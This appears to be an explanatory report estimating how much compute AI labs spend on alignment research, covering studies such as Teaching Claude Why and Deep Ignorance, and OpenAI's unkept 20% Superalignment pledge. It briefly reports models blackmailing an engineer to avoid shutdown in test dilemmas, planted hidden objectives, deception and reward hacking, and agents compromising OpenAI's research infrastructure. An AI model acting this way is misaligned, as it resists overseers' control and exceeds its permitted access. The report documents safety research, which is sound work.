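Anthropic often tests alignment methods on its own commercial models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They published the size of each dataset, but the models' sizes are secret. The table shows how much compute the training would take if Claude Sonnet 4 used 20 billion or 400 billion parameters per token, two assumed sizes chosen to give a wide range.

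| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions | H100-hours at 20 billion | H100-hours at 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% | 2.5 | 51 |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% | 2.4 | 49 |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% | 7 | 143 |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% | 0.25 | 5 |

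Even at the larger size, the most expensive run in the table costs less than $400. The best dataset was also the smallest, so the compute used for a training run doesn't reliably indicate how valuable it is. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data to find that dataset, and they describe this as one of the most important parts of the work. If they had made 100 runs on 30 million tokens each, they would have used about 250 H100-hours at the smaller size and 5,000 at the larger.

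Writing the data may have taken more compute than training on it. To make the advice dataset, Claude wrote scenarios, drafted the user's request, reviewed the draft, wrote a response and rewrote it. If each step produced as many tokens as the final dataset, the writing took 30 million operations per parameter, while training took 18 million. The 30 million excludes the compute Claude needed to read its instructions and earlier drafts.

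Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their comparisons with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples, because it let them try new ideas faster. They then used reinforcement learning to check that the improvements lasted. They ran it on four versions of a model in Claude's smaller Haiku class and used several mixtures of training tasks on a version of Sonnet 4.

A reinforcement learning run is much harder to estimate, because it depends on three uncertain numbers:

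| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 20 billion | 400 billion |
| Tokens generated | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Utilisation | 20% | 5% |
| H100-hours for one run | 28 | 22,500 |

The uncertainties multiply, so the high estimate is 800 times the low one. In dollars, the estimates range from under $80 to about $62,000. An outsider could narrow the range by learning any one of the three numbers, but knowing the number of tokens would still leave an eightyfold gap.

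Open-source replications only partly help in estimating how much compute a company's original experiment used. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study in which it gave a model a hidden objective to test whether auditors could find it. In December, it released an open-source replication. The replication's compute is easier to estimate because the size of an open model is public, but the original model may have been much larger or taken more attempts to train.

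### Training from scratch

Some alignment questions concern what a model learns from its original training data, and answering them properly requires training new models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, and filtering did not reduce their unrelated abilities. By the rule of six, an attack of that length takes about 9 H100-hours if the attacker trains every parameter.

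The study is especially useful for checking compute estimates because it reports both operations and chip-hours. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the rule of six gives 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. O'Brien and colleagues measured 3.14 × 10²² FLOP, or 8.32 FLOP per parameter per token rather than six. Most of the difference arose because they saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed.

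The repeated calculations barely affect an estimate in chip-hours. O'Brien and colleagues reported 56% utilisation, counting those calculations as useful work. Without them, utilisation would be about 41%, so the rule of six at 40% utilisation gives 15,900 H100-hours per model, within 2% of the reported 15,632. At $2.74 an hour, one model would cost about $43,000.

Their contract for training compute was $476,000. The paper's fullest comparison of filters, in an appendix, covers five models. If these models shared early training wherever their data matched, they took about 50,000 H100-hours, or $136,000. If each needed a complete run, they took 78,000 H100-hours, or $214,000. The contract is therefore 2.2 to 3.5 times what an outsider would estimate by adding up the five models. Some of the gap might come from higher hourly prices or from other training runs, since the team also trained models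 on deliberately corrupted biology documents.

Filtering the data took about 0.25% as many FLOP as one training run and 18% as many chip-hours. The model that classified documents used about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, equivalent to 54 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. But O'Brien and colleagues ran the filters for about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 H100-hours. The H100s may have been idle while ordinary processors did the initial keyword search.

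*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used models of the same size to test whether training on documents about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, equal to about 1% of the training data, reduced the rate at which a model chose misaligned actions from 45% to 9%. Documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate to 51%. Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours.

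The study compares four main models but did not need four complete training runs. The unfiltered model came from *Deep Ignorance*, and Tice and colleagues repeated only the last stage of its training. The other three took about 60,000 H100-hours, worth $164,000, which is more than the estimate for Gemma Scope. An outsider who counted all four models and then added *Deep Ignorance* would count the reused training twice.

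Tice and colleagues also found that adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. That stage would take about 2,000 H100-hours, so later studies of this method could use far less compute.

Researchers outside the large AI companies led both studies, so their compute doesn't belong in a minimum estimate for any lab. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), a collaboration with the software company AE Studio, is a better candidate. It uses models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters to test a way of storing dangerous knowledge in parts of a model that the developer can switch off. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, training the largest model would take about 2,100 H100-hours and the smallest about 13 minutes on one H100.

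### When the expensive models already exist

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), from OpenAI's Superalignment team, reports one of the best-known early alignment experiments on a frontier model. The team trained strong models on answers from weaker ones to imitate people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the performance gap between itself and a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2. Training GPT-4 to also favor its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%.

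"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The compute originally used to train these models spanned seven orders of magnitude, but the alignment experiments only fine-tuned them. For chess, each student model trained on 50,000 puzzles for five passes. At 300 tokens per puzzle, this is 75 million tokens, or about 32 H100-hours for every 100 billion parameters the model uses per token. Training the same model from scratch on 7.5 trillion tokens would take 100,000 times as much compute.

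An estimate for the project therefore depends on who trained the smaller models and why. If each model took a tenth as much compute to train as the next larger one, the smaller models together took about 11% as much as GPT-4, far more than all the fine-tuning used. OpenAI may well have trained them for other purposes, in which case the alignment team used no extra compute to train them. Burns and colleagues also saved compute by choosing their settings on the smaller models.

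### Studies that mostly run models

Some alignment studies train no models and use nearly all of their compute to run existing ones. In one 2025 project, Anthropic generated more than 300,000 queries that forced models from four companies to choose between competing values, such as being helpful and following a rule. If ten models each answered every query with 1,000 tokens, they would have written 3 billion tokens. Generating those tokens with models that use 100 billion parameters per token would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1,700 H100-hours at 10% utilisation, compared with 30 H100-hours for fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

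Much of that work would have run on other companies' chips. When an Anthropic researcher queries an OpenAI model, the model usually runs on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI may record the compute as serving a customer. Any measurement of Anthropic's own chips would therefore leave out part of the compute used for Anthropic's safety research.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI agents can now propose alignment methods, write the code and run the experiments. These experiments often come with better cost figures than human projects, because researchers want to compare the agents with people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a version of the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap on one dataset in 800 combined hours, while two human researchers had recovered 23% after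 a week.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the project cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked, including both the agents' tokens and model training. The agents trained small models, with half a billion and 4 billion parameters. If each agent used one H100 full-time, renting the chips would make up only an eighth of the cost, and the agents' tokens would make up the rest.

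API prices are hard to convert into compute because they include the seller's profit and other expenses. At $2.74 an hour, $18,000 would rent one H100 for about 6,600 hours. Anthropic probably used fewer chip-hours, since it was running its own model.

When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A lab estimating the compute needed to find a method that works in production would have to include the compute used for follow-up tests like this one and for methods that work only on small models.

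*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied agents to ten problems, including deception and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents produced 1,601 methods, each of which took about 30 minutes of training on one H200. The training took about 800 chip-hours in total, or $2,200 at the H100 price. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each for tokens, so running them cost up to $9,600. Here too, running the agents cost more than training the models. Hiring human researchers for the same number of hours would cost $360,000 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

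The $4 rate covers only the agents' tokens, so it isn't directly comparable with the $22 in the earlier project. The 800 chip-hours also exclude the larger follow-up experiments. In one, 24 agents worked for a week on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. If each agent used four chips throughout, that experiment would have taken about 16,000 chip-hours, twenty times as many as training all the methods in the main study.

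In another test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data over about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If 50 sets were that size and had 1,000 tokens per example, training took about 50 H100-hours for every 100 billion parameters that Opus uses per token. Each attempt was also scored using test conversations, which may have taken more compute than the training.

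Chen and colleagues expect harder alignment problems to need much longer experiments, because some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. With agents, the number of human researchers no longer limits how many experiments a lab can run. At $22 an hour, a thousand agents working around the clock for a year would cost about $193 million.

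## What share of research compute does the published work add up to?

Six alignment projects that Anthropic published in 2026 used somewhere between $70,000 and $600,000 of compute in total. The company probably spent about $11 billion on research compute over roughly the same period, so the projects account for less than 0.01% of it. A generous allowance for pilots and failed runs raises the share to about 0.06% at most. A separate estimate, based on how much AI each researcher uses, also gives about 0.06% for a team of 25 at OpenAI, but leaves out the team's experiments.

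### How much compute the labs have

Calculating the share requires estimates of the lab's total compute and how much of it goes to research. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated how many H100-equivalents the largest labs had available in December 2025. The table gives the figures for four of these labs.

| Lab | Median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
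| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's own figure for its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta's AI lab | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI converted this to a number of chips using the power that each Nvidia model draws and the mix of models Nvidia was selling. As a check, Epoch AI also worked from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and got 1.64 million chips, which is very close to the capacity-based estimate.

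Anthropic has not disclosed its computing capacity, so Epoch AI relied on a leaked OpenAI memo that estimated it at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Fast growth late in the year or Anthropic's cheaper chips might explain the mismatch.

For the other two labs, the hard part is separating the lab's compute from its parent company's. Epoch AI's median estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's working chips is 46%, but the interval runs from 32% to 67%. Epoch AI calls its equivalent figure for Meta "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

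Epoch AI (2026) gets the intervals by drawing a random value for each uncertain input, repeating this many times and keeping the middle 90% of the results. The estimates describe the chips a lab could use, some of which will have been idle.

Less is public about how much of this compute goes to research. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers, which gives research roughly $8 billion and 900,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, but gives no exact share. Alphabet's accounts are weak evidence that DeepMind had around 1 million H100-equivalents for research.

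Uncertainty about the size of the fleets matters little because the published projects are so small. Gemma Scope 2 took an estimated 120,000 H100-hours, which a million H100-equivalents would supply in about seven minutes. If DeepMind's research fleet were half that size, it would take about 14 minutes.

### A floor for Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic published several alignment projects in 2026 with enough detail for an outsider to estimate how much compute they used. The table converts the earlier estimates to dollars at $2.74 per H100-hour.

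| Project | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *Teaching Claude Why*, fine-tuning | $700 | $13,700 |
| *Teaching Claude Why*, reinforcement learning | $600 | $493,000 |
| *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* | $39,000 | $72,000 |
| *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| *Modular Pretraining* | $5,800 | $5,800 |
| AuditBench | $4,500 | $4,500 |
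| *Model Spec Midtraining* | $150 | $150 |
| Total | $69,000 | $607,000 |

The figures for *Teaching Claude Why* assume 100 fine-tuning runs and eight reinforcement learning runs, on models that use between 20 billion and 400 billion parameters per token. The range for the automated researchers depends on whether each agent in the week-long follow-up used one chip or four. The range also includes the agents' tokens, at $4 an hour throughout. The single figures are uncertain too. For example, the one for *Modular Pretraining* covers only the largest model.

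The list is far from complete. It includes nothing from Anthropic's interpretability team, whose largest projects use models of undisclosed size. Adding an autoencoder like the 34-million-feature one for Claude 3 Sonnet would raise the total by $25,000 to $250,000, under the earlier assumptions about width and training tokens.

The next step is to find the research compute for the same period. Labs use compute some time before they publish the results, and Denain and Wu allow for this by matching each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later. With the same lag, projects from 2026 correspond to spending between October 2025 and September 2026:

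| Quarter | Anthropic's compute spending |
|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.5 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $3 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $10 billion |
| Total | $21.5 billion |

The figure for the last quarter comes from Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and includes some spending on other infrastructure. The two figures before it come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which cites press reports. The figure for late 2025 assumes that Anthropic's spending grew steadily over the year to its reported total of $6.8 billion.

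If half of the $21.5 billion went to research, Anthropic's research compute cost about $11 billion, and the floor is between 0.0006% and 0.006%. The half is a guess. Research took more than half in 2025, but Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so serving customers may well have taken more than research did. If research took only a third, the floor would be 1.5 times as high.

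Counting chips gives a similar answer. Half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 would supply about 5.2 billion H100-hours in a year. At $2.74 per H100-hour, the six projects are equivalent to 25,000 to 222,000 H100-hours, or 0.0005% to 0.004% of that supply.

OpenAI's work in 2024 is another useful comparison because its research spending that year is better known. Training the GPT-4 autoencoder took between 11,000 and 66,000 H100-hours. At about $2 an hour, a typical price at the time, that would cost $22,000 to $132,000, or at most 0.003% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute. OpenAI published other safety work in 2024, so the minimum share for all of it would be higher, but it would take more than 300 projects of this size to reach 1%.

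### Allowing for pilots and failed runs

Papers mostly describe the experiments that worked, and outsiders rarely know how much compute a safety team used on the rest. They know more about model development, where the final training run is comparable to the published experiment. Denain and Wu's figures for three companies can therefore provide a rough multiplier for estimating a team's total compute from its published experiments. The multiplier is 1 divided by the share of research compute spending that went to final runs.

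| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

Z.ai's figure covers only what it paid outside providers, not the hardware it owned. For OpenAI, Epoch AI used press reports about documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. If OpenAI spread the costs over three years, the final runs' share would fall to about 8%.

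The cost of OpenAI's final runs is also uncertain, and GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give about $390 million, around four fifths of the total for all final runs. The lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion, although all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

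Multiplying the low estimate for Anthropic's six projects by 4.4 gives $300,000, and multiplying the high estimate by 10.4 gives $6.3 million. That range is 0.003% to 0.06% of $11 billion.

A ratio from model development may not apply to safety research. That ratio includes whole projects that came to nothing, as well as pilots. A safety team has unpublished projects too, but not necessarily in the same proportion to its papers.

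A lab has good reason to test its ideas on much smaller models before a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A fine-tuning run that costs $5 doesn't need that caution, so the team may make a hundred full-size attempts and publish the best one. In that case the right multiplier could be far above 10.

However, the few safety projects with fuller records suggest a lower one. The comparison of transcoders used six or seven times as much compute as its five main transcoders. For *Deep Ignorance*, the contract for training compute was 2.2 to 3.5 times the estimated cost of the five models in its main comparison. These are only two projects, and neither came from a frontier lab.

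Denain and Wu also consider whether companies that can learn from the frontier need fewer experiments of their own. They draw no firm conclusion, because MiniMax's high share for final runs fits this idea but Z.ai's share does not. If the idea is right, a safety team repeating an established method should need a smaller multiplier than one inventing a method. For example, DeepMind largely reused its earlier training method for Gemma Scope 2.

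The multiplier also counts some failures twice. The estimate for *Teaching Claude Why* already includes 100 fine-tuning runs, and the estimates for the two studies of automated researchers include the agents' unsuccessful attempts. Applying the multiplier only to the other costs lowers the range to between $110,000 and $5.3 million. The high estimate barely changes because it consists mostly of reinforcement learning costs.

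### An estimate per researcher

Another approach starts from people. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, the prices that outside customers pay. For a safety team of 25 people who work 250 days a year, this gives:

25 people × 250 days × $2,400 = $15 million a year

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put the company's 2026 compute budget at $50 billion in testimony that Epoch AI cites. If half of this goes to research, as in 2025, $15 million is 0.06% of research compute, and a team of 100 would account for 0.24%.

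List prices include OpenAI's profit, so the compute costs less than the list price. Epoch AI considered a margin of about 50% plausible for OpenAI's services in 2024. At that margin, the team's $15 million of AI use would cost OpenAI about $7.5 million to provide.

The median is a poor basis for a total because a few people use far more than everyone else. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), puts usage in mid-August at more than $600 a day for the median researcher and more than $7,000 for the person at the 90th percentile. If usage follows a lognormal distribution, a common pattern for quantities with a few very large values, the mean is about six times the median. The same ratio in November would put the mean at about $15,000 a day and the team's total at $94 million a year.

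A few heavy users could account for most of a small team's compute use. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that individual researchers used as much as $23,000 of compute a day. Three people at that level would use $17 million in 250 days, more than 25 median users would use combined.

Usage is also changing too fast for one day's figure to represent a year. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that the value of researchers' usage had recently been growing at that pace. The rise from $600 in August to $2,400 in the November report is two doublings. If the median had doubled every month for a year before reaching $2,400, the 25 people would have used only about $2.5 million over that year. Growth was probably slower at first, which would make the true total higher. But $15 million is a projection of current usage and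 would be a large overestimate for the previous twelve months.

The biggest omission is the compute for experiments. The $2,400 covers the AI that helps a researcher write code, monitor runs and analyse results. It does not cover training a model on thousands of chips, even if an agent starts the run. In the studies with automated researchers, the agents often cost more than the training, but most of those experiments used small models. If a team spent $5 on compute for experiments for every $1 on AI assistance, its total would be $90 million instead of $15 million.

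OpenAI's figure may not apply to safety staff either. The company counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its data miss some usage. Someone who designs tests or reads transcripts may need much less AI than an engineer who keeps several coding agents busy. But running nine agents around the clock at $22 an hour each, the rate in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, costs about $4,750 a day. One safety researcher running such a group would use twice OpenAI's median.

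### Which assumption moves the result most

The estimates cover different things, so they don't have to agree. The estimate based on published projects includes some experiments that the per-researcher estimate leaves out, but it omits most everyday use of AI, which the per-researcher estimate includes. The table shows how much each result changes when a single assumption moves from one end of its plausible range to the other.

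| Assumption | Range | Largest change in the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Published projects** | | |
| Compute for each reinforcement learning run | 28 to 22,500 H100-hours | 8 times |
| Multiplier for pilots and failed runs | 4.4 to 10.4 | 2.4 times |
| Size of Anthropic's fleet | 842,000 to 1,717,000 H100-equivalents | 2 times |
| Research's share of Anthropic's compute | One third to two thirds | 2 times |
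| Size of the fine-tuned Claude models | 20 billion to 400 billion parameters per token | 1.2 times |
| **Use per researcher** | | |
| Typical daily use | Median of $2,400 or mean of $15,000 | 6 times |
| Growth during the year | Monthly doubling or constant use | 6 times |
| Compute for experiments | None or five times the AI assistance | 6 times |

The estimated share for the published projects depends more on how much compute a few reinforcement learning runs used than on all the uncertainty about Anthropic's fleet. Knowing the number of tokens in those runs would therefore improve an outsider's lower bound more than a perfect count of the company's chips would.

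Unpublished work could change the estimate far more than any assumption in the table. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. That is about a hundred times the highest figure for the six published projects counted here, which already includes an allowance for pilots and failed runs. At that rate, safety work would take about $660 million of the $11 billion spent on research compute. Counting every published project would explain some of the difference, but explaining all of it would take about a hundred times as many projects of similar size.

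OpenAI's September report gives an example of how a lab can use a lot of compute on safety without producing a research project. After AI agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI restricted its reinforcement learning and tightened security. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments with its Astra models went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures.

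## What became of OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team it set up for this work probably received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, far less than the announcement led people to expect, and OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. But OpenAI worded the promise so loosely that it may still be able to keep it. Under the interpretation that requires the least compute, OpenAI could make up the shortfall with about 0.7% of its compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, if its compute tripled every year.

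### The promise

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, made the promise in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They announced that they would jointly lead a team with four years to find ways of controlling superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work.

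The announcement contains two versions of the promise. In the opening lines, Sutskever and Leike wrote that OpenAI was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they wrote that the compute would go to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years, and that they expected many teams to contribute. Anyone who read only the opening would assume the new team would get the compute. Under the later version, OpenAI can count any team's work on the problem toward the 20%.

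Both versions apply only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. People often dropped this limit when they repeated the promise. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" and referred to compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy. Leike also left out the limit when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

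OpenAI didn't define "secured" either. The word could cover only the chips already running, or also capacity that suppliers had agreed to provide later.

### What the team's members reported in 2024

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. In a series of posts, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) quoted another post, in which Leike described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. In the posts collected in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, he said OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models. Leike had co-led the team and was writing under his own name, so the posts are good evidence of a shortage, but they don't show how large it was.

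Four days after Leike's resignation, Fortune published an investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), that drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter.

A team that needed more chips between these reviews could ask for "flex" compute, meaning capacity beyond its budget. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals to the team, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

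If this account is right, nobody had set the promised compute aside, and the team had to ask for chips every quarter like everyone else in the company. The refusals also rule out one innocent explanation for a low share, that a team of about 25 people had no use for more compute. One source told Kahn that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish its weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023.

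Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the problems had affected the team from the beginning. If so, the boardroom dispute can't be the main cause, and OpenAI was already falling short while Sutskever sat on its board.

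All of these people spoke anonymously. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised the company, though Altman later said that it had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing the paperwork. The sources' account is more credible because they had something to lose by talking, but readers can't judge how much each of them knew about the company's budgets.

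### OpenAI's defence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's posts, thanking him and describing how the company would approach safety from then on. Kahn reports that they emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work to make future models safe.

On 22 July 2024, five members of the US Senate wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour the promise. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold the promise, NDTV reported. Kwon wrote that the promise had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team alone. The next day, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire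 company".

OpenAI has therefore described the promise in four different ways:

| Statement | Share | Compute it applies to | Period | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 announcement, opening lines | 20% | Secured by July 2023 | Not stated | "This effort", just after the news of the team |
| 2023 announcement, further down | 20% | Secured by July 2023 | Four years | Superintelligence alignment, by many teams |
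| Kwon's letter, 2024 | At least 20% | Secured by July 2023 | Several years | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post, 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety across the company |

Kwon was partly right about the original wording. Sutskever and Leike had written that they expected many teams to contribute, so OpenAI can fairly count work on superintelligence alignment done outside the Superalignment team toward the 20%.

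But the announcement doesn't support counting all safety work toward the 20%. Sutskever and Leike described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse. Testing a new version of ChatGPT for harmful answers would count toward the promise as Kwon and Altman described it a year later, but not as it was made in 2023. Kwon also didn't tell the senators how much compute safety work had received, so they could not check the promise under either definition.

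### A figure of 1% to 2%

The first number for the team's compute appeared in April 2026, in a New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the newsletter thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its compute at between 1% and 2% of the company's total. A researcher on the team said most of it was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the reporters that the commitment "was a pretty effective retention tool".

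The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI disputes this account of which chips went to which work, but they record no similar objection to the 1% to 2% figure. Tech Brew reports that Altman told the magazine OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

A team's share of computing power depends on the age of its chips as well as their number. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, has less than a third of the H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision. If half of OpenAI's chips had been A100s and half H100s, a team with 2% of the chips, all of them A100s, would have had only about 1% of the computing power. It isn't clear whether the four sources were estimating the share of chips or the share of computing power.

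Their percentage also refers to all of OpenAI's compute, including what it used to serve customers. If half of the total went to research, as it did in 2025, the team had 2% to 4% of research compute.

Some of the four may also have talked to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent. One of Kahn's sources had mentioned "1% or 2%" in 2024, as an example of how little OpenAI might provide in the early years. But Leike's public posts are consistent with both reports, and OpenAI did not give a figure when the senators directly invited it to. The team's share was probably about 1% to 2%.

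Even this share was a lot of compute by the standards of published safety research. If OpenAI's fleet tripled each year, Epoch AI's estimate for December 2025 implies that OpenAI had roughly 190,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. The team's share would be 1,900 to 3,900 of them, or about 80 to 155 for each of its 25 members. Over ten months, that share could supply 14 million to 28 million H100-hours.

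Training OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder took at most 66,000 H100-hours, by the earlier estimate. The team's share would have been enough for more than two hundred such projects, or more than a hundred if the fleet was half as large. Some of the chips may have been idle or poorly used, but the gap suggests that safety teams can use far more compute than anyone could infer from their papers.

### What the Musk trial added

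Several of the people involved testified in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused them of betraying its nonprofit purpose. The testimony reported in the press included nothing new about compute.

One reason is that the judge told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. She said the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's lawyers concentrated on Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported, and cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and the former board member Helen Toner.

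Murati would have been the most useful witness, since she had reportedly told Leike that the promise was unrealistic. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes her video deposition, in which she testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. The lawyers questioning her also asked whether Altman had been honest with her and whether he had undermined her, but none of the reported questions were about the Superalignment team's chips.

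The jury rejected Musk's case against OpenAI in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its original structure, so the verdict doesn't help settle whether OpenAI kept its compute promise.

### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The source could see at least three possibilities: 20% each year for four years, 5% each year for four years, and 1% or 2% in each of the first three years with most of the promised compute in the fourth.

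Let C be the compute that OpenAI's July 2023 fleet could supply in one year. Suppose the company had C in the first year and its compute then tripled annually, to 3C, 9C and 27C. If the promise was a fixed 0.2C spread evenly over four years, OpenAI had to provide 0.05C a year. In the second year, this would be 0.05C ÷ 3C, or 1.7% of its compute.

The table shows the share of each year's compute that OpenAI would owe. The last row uses the most generous interpretation, in which the amount of compute promised grows with the company.

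| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2C in total, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2C |
| 0.2C in total, with 0.02C in each of the first three years | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2C |
| 0.2C every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8C |
| A fifth of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8C |

The largest total is forty times the smallest. Even if OpenAI owed 0.2C every year, which would have seemed generous in 2023, that amount would be less than 1% of its compute by the fourth year.

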